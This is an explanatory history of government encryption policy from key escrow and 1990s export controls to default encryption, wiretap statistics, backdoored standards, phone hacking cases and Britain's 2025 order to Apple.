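The government kept pursuing key escrow after the phones failed to sell. Later proposals dropped the secret chip and let private firms, or in some cases a large company itself, hold the keys. Officials now tended to call the idea "key recovery" and presented it partly as a service to users, who might otherwise lose their data if they lost a key. They also tied export licences to it. In December 1996 the Commerce Department said it aimed to create a "worldwide key management infrastructure" based on escrow and recovery. Its rules required the firms holding keys to answer government requests within two hours, day or night, while a British proposal of March 1997 allowed one hour.

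In May 1997 eleven specialists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, examined what it would take for any such system to give governments access that was fast, hidden from the user and available almost everywhere. Their report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), left aside whether governments ought to have that access.

Critics of key escrow first disputed that businesses wanted the same kind of access as the police. A company may need a spare key to its stored files, but it doesn't need one for phone calls, because callers can ring again if a key fails. A company can also keep its spare keys in its own office, where the manager knows who is asking for one, and it has no reason to hide the request from the employee who uses the key. Police access requires a more distant key holder who will not warn the user, so the person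 most likely to notice a fraudulent request does not learn of it.

Key recovery also takes away forward secrecy, which ordinary encryption can provide with little effort. Two phones can create a key for one call and destroy it when the call ends. After that, even the callers cannot decrypt a recording, and a thief who steals a later key learns nothing about the earlier call. A recovery system has to preserve some means of decrypting the call, perhaps for years, and someone must guard it throughout.

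More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might have asked for keys, and foreign agencies would have wanted them too. For every request, the firm holding the key would have had to confirm who was asking, check the court order, find the right user and dates, and send the material securely, all within two hours. A criminal who stole one police officer's electronic signature could have used it to forge requests for other people's keys.

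Each safeguard made key escrow more expensive. Splitting a key between two holders at least doubled the cost of holding it, because each part is normally as long as the whole key. The cheapest design encrypted every user's keys with a single key belonging to the recovery firm, so a leak of that key would expose everyone's secrets. Abelson and colleagues thought a global system might cost many billions of dollars.

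That figure was a guess, and they said that nobody had yet produced a workable account of the costs. They also did not try to count the crimes that recovery might help to solve, so their paper could not settle whether the benefits justified the costs. They did establish that the danger came from the government's requirements and would remain whichever cipher or key holder it chose. Experience gave this some support. The NSA was perhaps the most skilled cryptographic organisation in the world, yet outsiders had found several flaws in Clipper, which was a far smaller system. The argument is weaker against a scheme that covers only stored files and allows weeks for each request, but such a scheme would not have enabled police wiretaps.

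### Who defeated it

The US government had abandoned key escrow by the end of the 1990s. Information Week's *The Data Security Furor* (1994) described opposition from "everyone from Wall Street information system executives to Internet cyberpunks". Civil liberties groups, academics and politicians from both parties also opposed it.

Jarvis and Martin considered several reasons why the White House abandoned key escrow, including the spread of free encryption software, court challenges to the government's rules, and resistance in Congress. They concluded that the most important was the technology industry's warning that escrow would stop American firms from growing abroad. Their evidence is interviews with only about a dozen participants, conducted nearly thirty years later, and participants may want to protect their reputations. An earlier study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields gave more weight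 to Congress, which they thought would have ended the policy if the White House had not. The two explanations are compatible, since legislators who worried about American exports were responding to the same industry.

The public kept its power to refuse Clipper, because people remained free to use encryption to which the government had no key. Most could refuse without effort or organisation, simply by not buying an expensive telephone. A legal ban on the alternatives, which the FBI wanted, would have been much harder for individuals to resist on their own. Organised opposition mattered in the fight against such a ban, and large companies had the money and access to politicians that privacy campaigners lacked.

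There is less evidence that the public gained any power to decide together. Most people polled opposed the chip, but officials adopted the standard anyway, and Congress passed none of the bills for or against escrow before the government dropped it. The public and the software industry wanted the same outcome, so we can't tell from this episode whether public opinion would have prevailed alone. The companies' support was also conditional. They objected to a policy that threatened their foreign sales, and the government might have won some of them over by offering them enough business, as it had with AT&T.

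## Export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

Export controls already gave US officials more influence over encryption than the Clipper chip they were promoting. These controls require a government licence before a product, software or technical knowledge may go abroad or to foreign nationals. US law classed most encryption as a munition, on the same list as weapons, so companies that wanted to sell it abroad had to apply to the State Department, which consulted the NSA.

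No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption within the United States. According to the National Academies, the export controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their access to foreign communications would eventually shrink, but they wanted to slow the decline. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing, because exporters had to show officials their products.

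### What a licence allowed

As the National Academies explained, an exporter of strong encryption generally needed a separate licence for each transaction. The State Department could refuse a licence for reasons it kept secret, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on an easier way to export mass-market software. A program that encrypted data with either of two approved ciphers and a 40-bit key could move to the Commerce Department's list, which normally meant a single review. If the program used public-key cryptography to deliver that key to the recipient, the public key could be up to 512 bits long. Software for handling money could use encryption of any strength, and American companies could usually get licences for stronger encryption in their own foreign offices. The National Academies' committee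 found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The 40-bit limit made an enormous difference to an attacker who simply tries every key:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

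On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search. Few people could make a billion guesses a second in the early 1990s, but a search is easy to divide among many computers, since each can try a different range of keys.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption on an order form that somebody had sent to the browser company Netscape, under a fictitious name and address, as a challenge. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to try possible keys, and found the right one in eight days, after slightly more than half the possibilities. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a key for the 56-bit DES cipher in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine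 that cost less than $250,000. The EFF was somewhat lucky, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys.

Spending eight days to decrypt one order form would not have been worthwhile for a thief collecting credit card numbers. The same effort was quite practical for someone who wanted a particular company's plans, and an intelligence agency could presumably break the encryption much faster. Encryption under the limit also protected people less each year, because computers kept getting faster while the permitted key stayed at 40 bits.

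### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

PGP did not keep to the limit. Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, released it for free in June 1991. A friend of his copied it to computer bulletin boards, according to The Independent, and Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) reported that people in London and Moscow soon had it. Later versions used 128-bit keys, so anyone with a computer and some patience could have encryption that no known search could break, whether or not their government approved.

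US Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, and he spent the next three years under criminal investigation. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in a letter (*Dubois' correspondence*) that exporting a munition without a licence could bring up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Mailing a disk of encryption software abroad was clearly an export, but it was unclear whether putting the software online was. The National Academies could find no official document saying who the exporter was when an American put a program on an American computer and a foreigner downloaded it. In March 1994 the State Department advised one enquirer that he could post encryption software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, provided that a public notice gave the current name and said the software was for US and Canadian use only. This would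 have done little to stop people abroad, who could read the same notice.

Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without explaining why. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) noted that Zimmermann had maintained throughout that he did not put the program on the internet himself. Because no court ruled on whether posting software was an export, other programmers faced the same uncertainty.

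By then Zimmermann's supporters had found a legal way around the export rules, which did not cover printed matter. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version, corrected the scanning errors and turned it back into a working program.

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same distinction in court. The State Department had let him export a book containing the source code of several ciphers but refused a licence for a diskette containing the same code. It argued that a diskette would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to encrypt their messages. That was true, because code in a book must first be typed or scanned, but only one person has to do this and everyone else can copy the result. The judge dismissed Karn's case as a foreign policy dispute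 that courts should not decide.

### Code as speech

Two other plaintiffs did better. One was Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method called Snuffle while a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, officials told him he needed one for the source code, a set of instructions in English and even an academic paper about the method. After he sued, they dropped the requirement for the paper.

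On 6 May 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's district court victory by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence for it was a "prior restraint", a demand for official permission before someone may speak. American courts permit such restraints only with strict safeguards, and the export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, a standard the court called "little better than no constraint at all". The rules set no deadline once an application went to the president, and rejected applicants could not ask a judge to review the decision.

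The dissenting judge thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Encryption Export Controls* summarises his argument that most people who use encryption code want to protect their messages, not to express anything by it. This fairly describes PGP's users, but not Bernstein, who wanted other cryptographers to examine his work.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after ruling for Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). After the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original three judges to reconsider. In February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code, but the appeal ruling in his favour was no longer a precedent.

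Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he submitted were on its export control list. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In April 2000, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

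That ruling stood, but it did not strike down the export rules. The court said that national security could outweigh free speech if the government showed that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and it returned the case to the lower court to consider under the new rules. The ruling was binding in only four states. Neither court held that people have a right to use encryption, and both cases concerned source code that programmers read, rather than the finished software that most people run.

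### How the government retreated

The National Academies published their study of encryption policy in 1996. Congress had asked for it, and several of its authors had held senior posts in defence or intelligence, so officials could not easily dismiss it as the work of campaigners. As Vermeer recounts, the study concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". It recommended relaxing the export controls in stages rather than abolishing them.

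In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The move changed less than it seemed to, because the Justice Department gained a vote on policy and officials still did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. Companies could export 56-bit encryption, but only if they promised to develop a key recovery system within two years. Clinton's order also stated that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it might convey, presumably in response to Bernstein's lawsuit.

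The administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. The new rules came out on 31 December, five months after EFF's machine showed that a small organisation could break 56-bit encryption in days.

In the same month, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including the United States, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. The group coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and its earlier rules had exempted mass-market encryption software altogether. The Clinton administration wanted other countries to share its restrictions, and on paper the agreement achieved this. However, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that each member decides for itself how to apply the group's control list, and none can veto another's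 exports. In 2000 the European Union abolished controls on encryption traded between its members, and the United States followed with easier rules for exports to Europe.

By then the US government had lifted most of its restrictions. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private customers almost everywhere after a single technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Exports to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism were still banned, and companies had to report some sales afterwards.

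Congress never voted on these changes. A bill to relax the controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, had 258 co-sponsors in 1999, well over half of the House. The armed services and intelligence committees rewrote it to be much stricter, and it never reached the floor. The administration then made many of the bill's changes itself. Software companies and their allies got most of what they wanted, but through executive decisions that a later president could reverse without Congress. The government also kept its power to restrict exports, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

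### Whether the controls failed

There is good evidence that the export controls delayed the use of strong encryption, which was their aim. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls on AI, gives the usual verdict that "the controls failed." It argues that knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and free software until industry pressure brought the restrictions down. That verdict would be right if the aim had been to keep strong encryption inside the United States permanently.

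Vermeer thinks export controls slowed the spread of encryption except among motivated users. This view relies on the National Academies, whose argument was about who made the world's software. American companies had more than half of worldwide sales of information technology. Few foreign firms offered ordinary office software with encryption built in, so customers who could not get it from an American company often went without. Critics called the controls pointless, citing a survey that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many of these were separate programs that people had to find, install and remember to use.

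Some foreign products were also weak. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and another foreign product advised users to choose an invented word such as "billbum". American products were not necessarily better. A reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

Export controls may not fully explain the delay, because few Americans used encryption either, even though they could legally buy any kind. The National Academies thought that the controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both responsible. Most people's messages stayed unencrypted for at least another decade after the controls had largely ended, which supports that view.

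The U.S. Department of Commerce was more confident. It determined that its controls achieved their purpose of denying exports that would be "contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests". But officials also decided which exports fit that description, so the controls were almost certain to meet this standard.

The controls helped intelligence agencies less against major powers, which made their own ciphers, and hostile governments, which had no qualms about using pirated software. They mattered more for smaller companies and poorer governments, which usually relied on whatever encryption they could buy. Some of these were worth listening to, so the delay probably did produce useful intelligence. The amount is secret, so outsiders can't say whether it justified the controls.

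The commercial cost is nearly as uncertain. One survey put known losses from the controls at $160 million in 1993, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said that $6 billion to $9 billion of annual revenue was at risk. The National Academies could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A lost sale is hard even to define, because a foreign customer may never contact an American firm and may have several reasons for buying elsewhere. Companies had an interest in high estimates. Some also told the committee privately that they were afraid to criticise the controls in public, in case officials held it against their next application.

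The damage to Americans' own security is better documented. Companies did not want to make and support two versions of everything, so they often sold the weaker, exportable version at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the administration deliberately used export rules to influence what Americans could buy, since no law limited domestic use. Netscape did make two versions of its browser. The one in shops offered 128-bit keys, but the downloadable one had to be weak enough to export, and far more Americans used the download because it was convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT with a 40-bit module as standard. Users in the United States could replace it with something stronger, but the National Academies expected many not to bother. The FBI, which supported the controls, told the Academies' committee that they may well have slowed sales of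 encryption inside the United States.

The controls worked best against people who made little effort to get encryption, and most of those people were of no interest to the NSA. Companies had less protection from foreign rivals, and customers had less protection from thieves, because the government wanted to read other people's messages. Encryption mainly helps defenders, so restricting it helped every attacker who could search through all the possible 40-bit keys, which a student could do by 1996.

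### Export-grade encryption after 2000

Weakened encryption remained in use long after companies were free to sell something better. Web servers had to work with browsers of both kinds, so their software supported export-grade keys as well as strong ones, and many operators never turned the old option off. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited it:

1. A browser asks a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
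2. An attacker between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the 1992 rules had allowed.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker finds the two primes behind the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Finding the primes took about seven hours and $100 worth of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could do the work once and use the result repeatedly. At the time of the announcement, about 37% of encrypted websites with browser-trusted certificates would supply a weak key. Visitors were at risk only if their browser had the bug, and the affected browsers included those on Apple and Android phones.

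Two months later another team announced Logjam, which did the same to the Diffie-Hellman exchange by forcing it to use a 512-bit prime. The flaw was in the rules that browsers and servers follow to set up a connection, so the attack did not need a bug in the browser. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, so after a week of preparatory calculation the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

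These percentages measure exposure, and nobody knows how many people lost anything. Software companies share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old option. But they had added it because of the export rules.

The TETRA case is in some ways worse, because users could not have discovered the weakness themselves. TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, armies, and railway and power grid operators use in many countries. It has several ciphers, and manufacturers could export one, TEA1, more freely than the rest. TEA1's key nominally had 80 bits, but in 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue revealed that the cipher reduces it to 32 bits before encrypting anything. The researchers needed less than a minute on an ordinary laptop to find a key by trying the possibilities.

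ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, denied that this was a backdoor and said that export control regulations had determined the strength of the encryption. ETSI had kept the ciphers secret for more than 25 years, and Midnight Blue learned how they worked only by extracting them from a radio. Buyers had believed that TEA1 had an 80-bit key and relied on it to protect police calls and the signals that control electrical substations.

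## Encryption by default and how governments responded

After the United States lifted most of its export restrictions in January 2000, almost anyone could get strong encryption, but using it was difficult. Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar had measured how difficult in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They gave twelve people a copy of PGP and 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. Most people started encrypting their communications years later, when companies turned encryption on by default.

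### Companies switch encryption on

Browsers load web pages over either HTTP, which anyone on the network between user and website can read or alter, or HTTPS, which is encrypted. In Google Chrome, HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The share has hardly grown since. Most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses such as home routers and office intranets, which can't easily get the certificates HTTPS needs. For public sites alone, the HTTPS share in 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android phones and Macs.

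People who browse the web did almost nothing to make encryption the default. Website operators installed certificates, which the non-profit Let's Encrypt had given away since 2015, and browsers pressured those who hadn't by marking their pages "Not Secure". Chrome now asks users for permission before making an unencrypted connection, a change DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced for all users that October in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

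A company that sets a default can also change it quickly. On 3 December 2026, the day after US agencies disclosed new weaknesses in ciphers now in use, Google gave websites until 15 March 2027 to stop relying on certificate issuers that use P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key. Google didn't need a law to set this deadline. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome will show a full-page warning before any site that misses it.

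Messaging changed even faster. On 5 April 2016 WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, finished switching on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company carrying it. In its announcement, *end-to-end encryption*, WhatsApp said it had more than a billion users and told them "you don't have to do a thing". The encryption came from the makers of Signal, a smaller messaging app. According to *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016), the work took a year and covered iPhones, Android phones and even old Nokia handsets. Meyer (2016) observed in *Why WhatsApp’s Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event* that few "normal" people had wanted heavy protection for their messages before Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the extent of state surveillance in 2013.

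WhatsApp passed three billion monthly users in 2025. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that its parent company, now called Meta, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its four main apps in the third quarter of 2026. That figure overstates the reach of encryption because it includes people who use only Facebook's news feed or Instagram.

Phones offer the best evidence that turning encryption on by default matters more than making it available. Android users could encrypt their devices from 2011 if they found the setting. In 2014 Apple made encryption automatic for any iPhone user with a passcode, and arranged the keys so that Apple itself could not unlock the phone. In March 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that about 95% of iPhones in use were encrypted, against less than 10% of Android phones. Cheap Android phones were also slower at encryption, so the default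 doesn't explain the whole gap. Google has required encryption on all new Android phones since Android 10 in 2019, so nearly every smartphone now on sale has it.

### What stayed visible

End-to-end encryption hides what people write, but the company still has to know where to deliver it. This leaves metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Metadata can reveal a lot about a person. For a study published in 2016, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University collected phone records from more than 800 volunteers. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group, spoken briefly to a medical laboratory and called the reporting line for a heart monitor. From these records alone, the researchers inferred that the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat, which they then confirmed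 from public sources.

An internal FBI guide from January 2021, which a transparency group obtained, compares what agents can get from different messaging apps. If agents had the right court order, WhatsApp would send them the source and destination of a suspect's messages every 15 minutes. Signal could supply only the dates when a user registered and last connected. Both apps use the same encryption, so the difference comes from what each company chooses to record.

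Backups were another gap. An iPhone normally copies its contents to Apple's iCloud service, and Apple keeps a key to most of these backups. According to the FBI guide, they may include WhatsApp messages, so investigators with a warrant can get conversations from Apple that WhatsApp could not hand over. Since 2021 WhatsApp has let users encrypt their backups with a key of their own, and Apple has offered something similar for iCloud since late 2022. But both options are off by default, and experience with PGP and early Android encryption suggests that most people won't turn them on.

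HTTPS does not hide data from the company that runs a website, because the encryption ends there. It stops a café's Wi-Fi operator from reading someone's Google searches, but Google still receives them. The same is true of most email, online documents and shopping records. Governments can demand this material from the companies, which often hold years of it.

### "Going dark" or a golden age for surveillance

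The FBI uses the term "going dark" for cases in which a judge authorises agents to read messages that they then cannot decrypt. In *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'* (2011), Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad accepted that encryption blocked some wiretaps, but argued that investigators had gained much more from phone location data, records of everyone's contacts, and large databases about individuals. They thought an agency would obviously choose its current powers, with both encryption and the new data, over the wiretaps of 1990, with neither.

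The Supreme Court case *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) shows what those powers include. Without a warrant, investigators had obtained 12,898 location points from a robbery suspect's phone company, covering 127 days of his movements. No police force in 1990 could have followed someone so closely for so long, let alone reconstructed his movements months later. The court ruled that police generally need a warrant for such records, so law can limit this kind of surveillance, but the ruling did not stop phone companies from keeping the records.

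The disagreement is partly about whether location and contact records can replace wiretaps. The records may be better for finding a gang's members, but they're worse for proving what the members agreed to do, as prosecutors often must.

For years the FBI could not show how often encryption stopped an investigation. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted in 2015 that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data" (The Intercept, 2015). In 2018 the bureau acknowledged that it had overstated the number of phones it could not open the previous year. It had cited nearly 7,800, but the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

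The courts' annual count of wiretaps is a better source. The table combines the state and federal figures in the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2015*, *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not decrypt | Share of all wiretaps not decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

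The increase began when default encryption spread. State wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from seven in 2015 to 57 in 2016, the year of WhatsApp's change, according to U.S. Courts. The table probably understates the problem, because prosecutors had not filed data for 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. Excluding those raises the share that encountered encryption to about 35%. Agents also avoid wiretaps they expect to fail. An FBI spokesman said that they "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors" (The Washington Times, 2016). This may explain some of the 58% fall in wiretaps since 2015, although the drop in 2025 had other causes, including the end of a backlog at the Drug Enforcement Administration.

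So the FBI correctly predicted that it would lose access to content, a problem that some critics wrongly dismissed because of the 2015 figures. But the same reports give little sign that investigations as a whole collapsed. They list 5,633 arrests from wiretaps in 2025, up from 4,448 in 2015, and arrests per wiretap roughly tripled. Convictions fell from 590 to 503, though many cases take longer than a year. These numbers are rough, since a single Florida court reported 869 of the 2025 arrests, and a Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder found that prosecutors interpret the reporting form differently. A wiretap that encounters encryption may also have captured many ordinary calls.

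The wiretap count does not measure Swire and Ahmad's side of the comparison, because it leaves out demands for stored email, backups and location records. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes that the count also excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance. Swire and Ahmad's conclusion is still plausible for most investigations, but it is weakest for crimes where people leave few records and plan everything in one encrypted chat.

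### A standard with a hidden weakness

Governments did not simply accept the loss of access, and one response was to weaken encryption before anyone used it. Every cipher needs keys that an attacker can't guess, so computers use programs that generate random-looking numbers. In 2006 NIST approved one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*:

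1. The generator holds a secret number, *s*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the digits of the result as its random number.
3. It multiplies *P* by *s* to get the secret number for the next round.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. They can recover *sQ* from an output by trying the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *sQ* by *e* gives *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which is the next secret number. They can then predict every later "random" number the generator produces, and the keys made from those numbers. Anyone else would have to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem to find *e*.

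Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse anyone, and the standard stayed in place. In September 2013, The New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through. Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in its software toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Few programmers would have chosen Dual_EC_DRBG, which was slow, but most customers keep the default. The NSA relied on this, as WhatsApp did, but to weaken encryption rather than spread it.

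NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The following year Juniper Networks, a maker of firewalls for companies and governments, discovered unauthorised code in its products. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that someone had replaced Juniper's value of *Q* in 2012, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. The design was meant to give access only to the holder of one secret number, but an outsider could take over that access by changing a constant.

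### Court orders and hacking tools

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered his iPhone 5C, which his employer owned, but didn't have the passcode. The phone could erase itself after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed increasing delays between them. Without those limits, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, at about 80 milliseconds per attempt.

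In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits. The government argued that it wanted to open one phone, that the suspect was dead and that the phone's owner had consented. Apple replied that it could not build such a tool for a single case, because prosecutors across the country had other phones waiting and foreign governments would ask for the same help. Apple had already given the FBI Farook's iCloud backups, but the last one was six weeks old. Investigators had also arranged for his iCloud password to be reset, which removed a chance to get a new backup from the phone.

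The case ended in March when the FBI paid an outside firm to break into the phone using a flaw the firm knew about. The FBI no longer needed Apple's help, which Apple had continued to refuse, so no higher court decided at the time whether the government could compel a company to weaken its own product.

Other governments bought that kind of access as a regular service. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and can turn on the microphone or read messages on the screen, where they are unencrypted. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. Without opening the link, he sent it to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that it would have installed Pegasus through three previously unknown flaws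 in the iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws within about ten days of learning about them.

Later versions of NSO's spyware did not need the victim to tap anything. In 2019 WhatsApp found that NSO's customers had targeted about 1,400 of its users through a flaw in its calling feature, which let the spyware infect a phone even if nobody answered. Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of those users as human-rights defenders and journalists. NSO maintained that it sold only to governments, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. A US jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge later cut the damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from attacking WhatsApp again.

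Strong encryption was not enough here because phones have software flaws. The defender's mathematical advantage in encryption grows as keys get longer, but a phone has millions of lines of code, and an attacker needs only a few mistakes in them. Although companies could fix each flaw for everyone at once, NSO could keep looking for more.

### Phone networks for criminals

Police also went after companies that sold encrypted phones mainly to criminals. EncroChat handsets cost about €1,000, plus €1,500 for six months' service, and came without a camera or microphone. French and Dutch investigators found the company's servers in France and in spring 2020 used them to send the phones malware disguised as an update. The malware copied messages from the handsets, so investigators did not need to break the encryption. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests worldwide by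 June 2023, from a network of about 60,000 users. Courts in several countries then had to decide whether defendants could properly challenge the evidence when France kept its hacking method secret.

The FBI went further with ANOM, an encrypted phone company that it secretly ran. After the bureau shut down a similar firm in 2018, an informant who had been developing a new device offered it to the FBI. The phones secretly sent a copy of each message, with its own key, to a server the investigators could read. Criminals recommended the phones to one another, and more than 12,000 devices reached over 100 countries. Police had read some 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests by the time they revealed the operation in June 2021.

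ANOM was key escrow without the users' knowledge, and it avoided the main commercial objection to the Clipper chip because customers thought they were buying privacy from the police. Both operations also weaken the claim that police need a way into everyone's encryption to reach organised crime. But they worked because criminals had gathered on specialist networks. Someone who plans a crime on WhatsApp is hidden among three billion other people, and no police force could justify infecting all their phones. The success of these operations therefore probably encourages careful criminals to move to ordinary apps, where the dispute about access is hardest to resolve.

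### Wiretap systems as a target

Some governments want the law to require companies to build access into their systems. The United States already does this for telephone networks. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to build their systems so that police with a court order can tap them, but it does not require them to decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes proposals to extend the law to more internet services and to require companies to keep the ability to decrypt.

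In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of several American carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The FBI had complained about encrypted communications for a decade, but in December officials from both agencies advised Americans to use them.

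Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against access mandates than their critics suggest. The hackers got into the carriers through ordinary flaws in network equipment, and from there they could have taken call records even if no wiretap system had existed. A Greek case is more direct evidence. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece switched on the interception feature built into its exchanges for police use and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. We can't tell from either event how often this happens, but both support the prediction that Abelson and colleagues made about key recovery in 1997, that systems built for government access would attract thieves.

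### The British order to Apple

British law allows ministers to give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators and forbids it to disclose the order. In early 2025 the government gave one to Apple over Advanced Data Protection, the optional feature that keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' own devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, so investigators with a warrant can again read most British users' backups. President Trump said the order was like something you hear about in China, and the US director of national intelligence ordered a legal review. In August 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain had since narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom and that Apple had gone back to court.

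For nearly two years, ministers would not say whether the notice existed. On 19 November 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that it did, rejecting the argument that this would harm national security (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty were also parties, having filed their own complaint in March 2025. The ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The tribunal will hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). In late November, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

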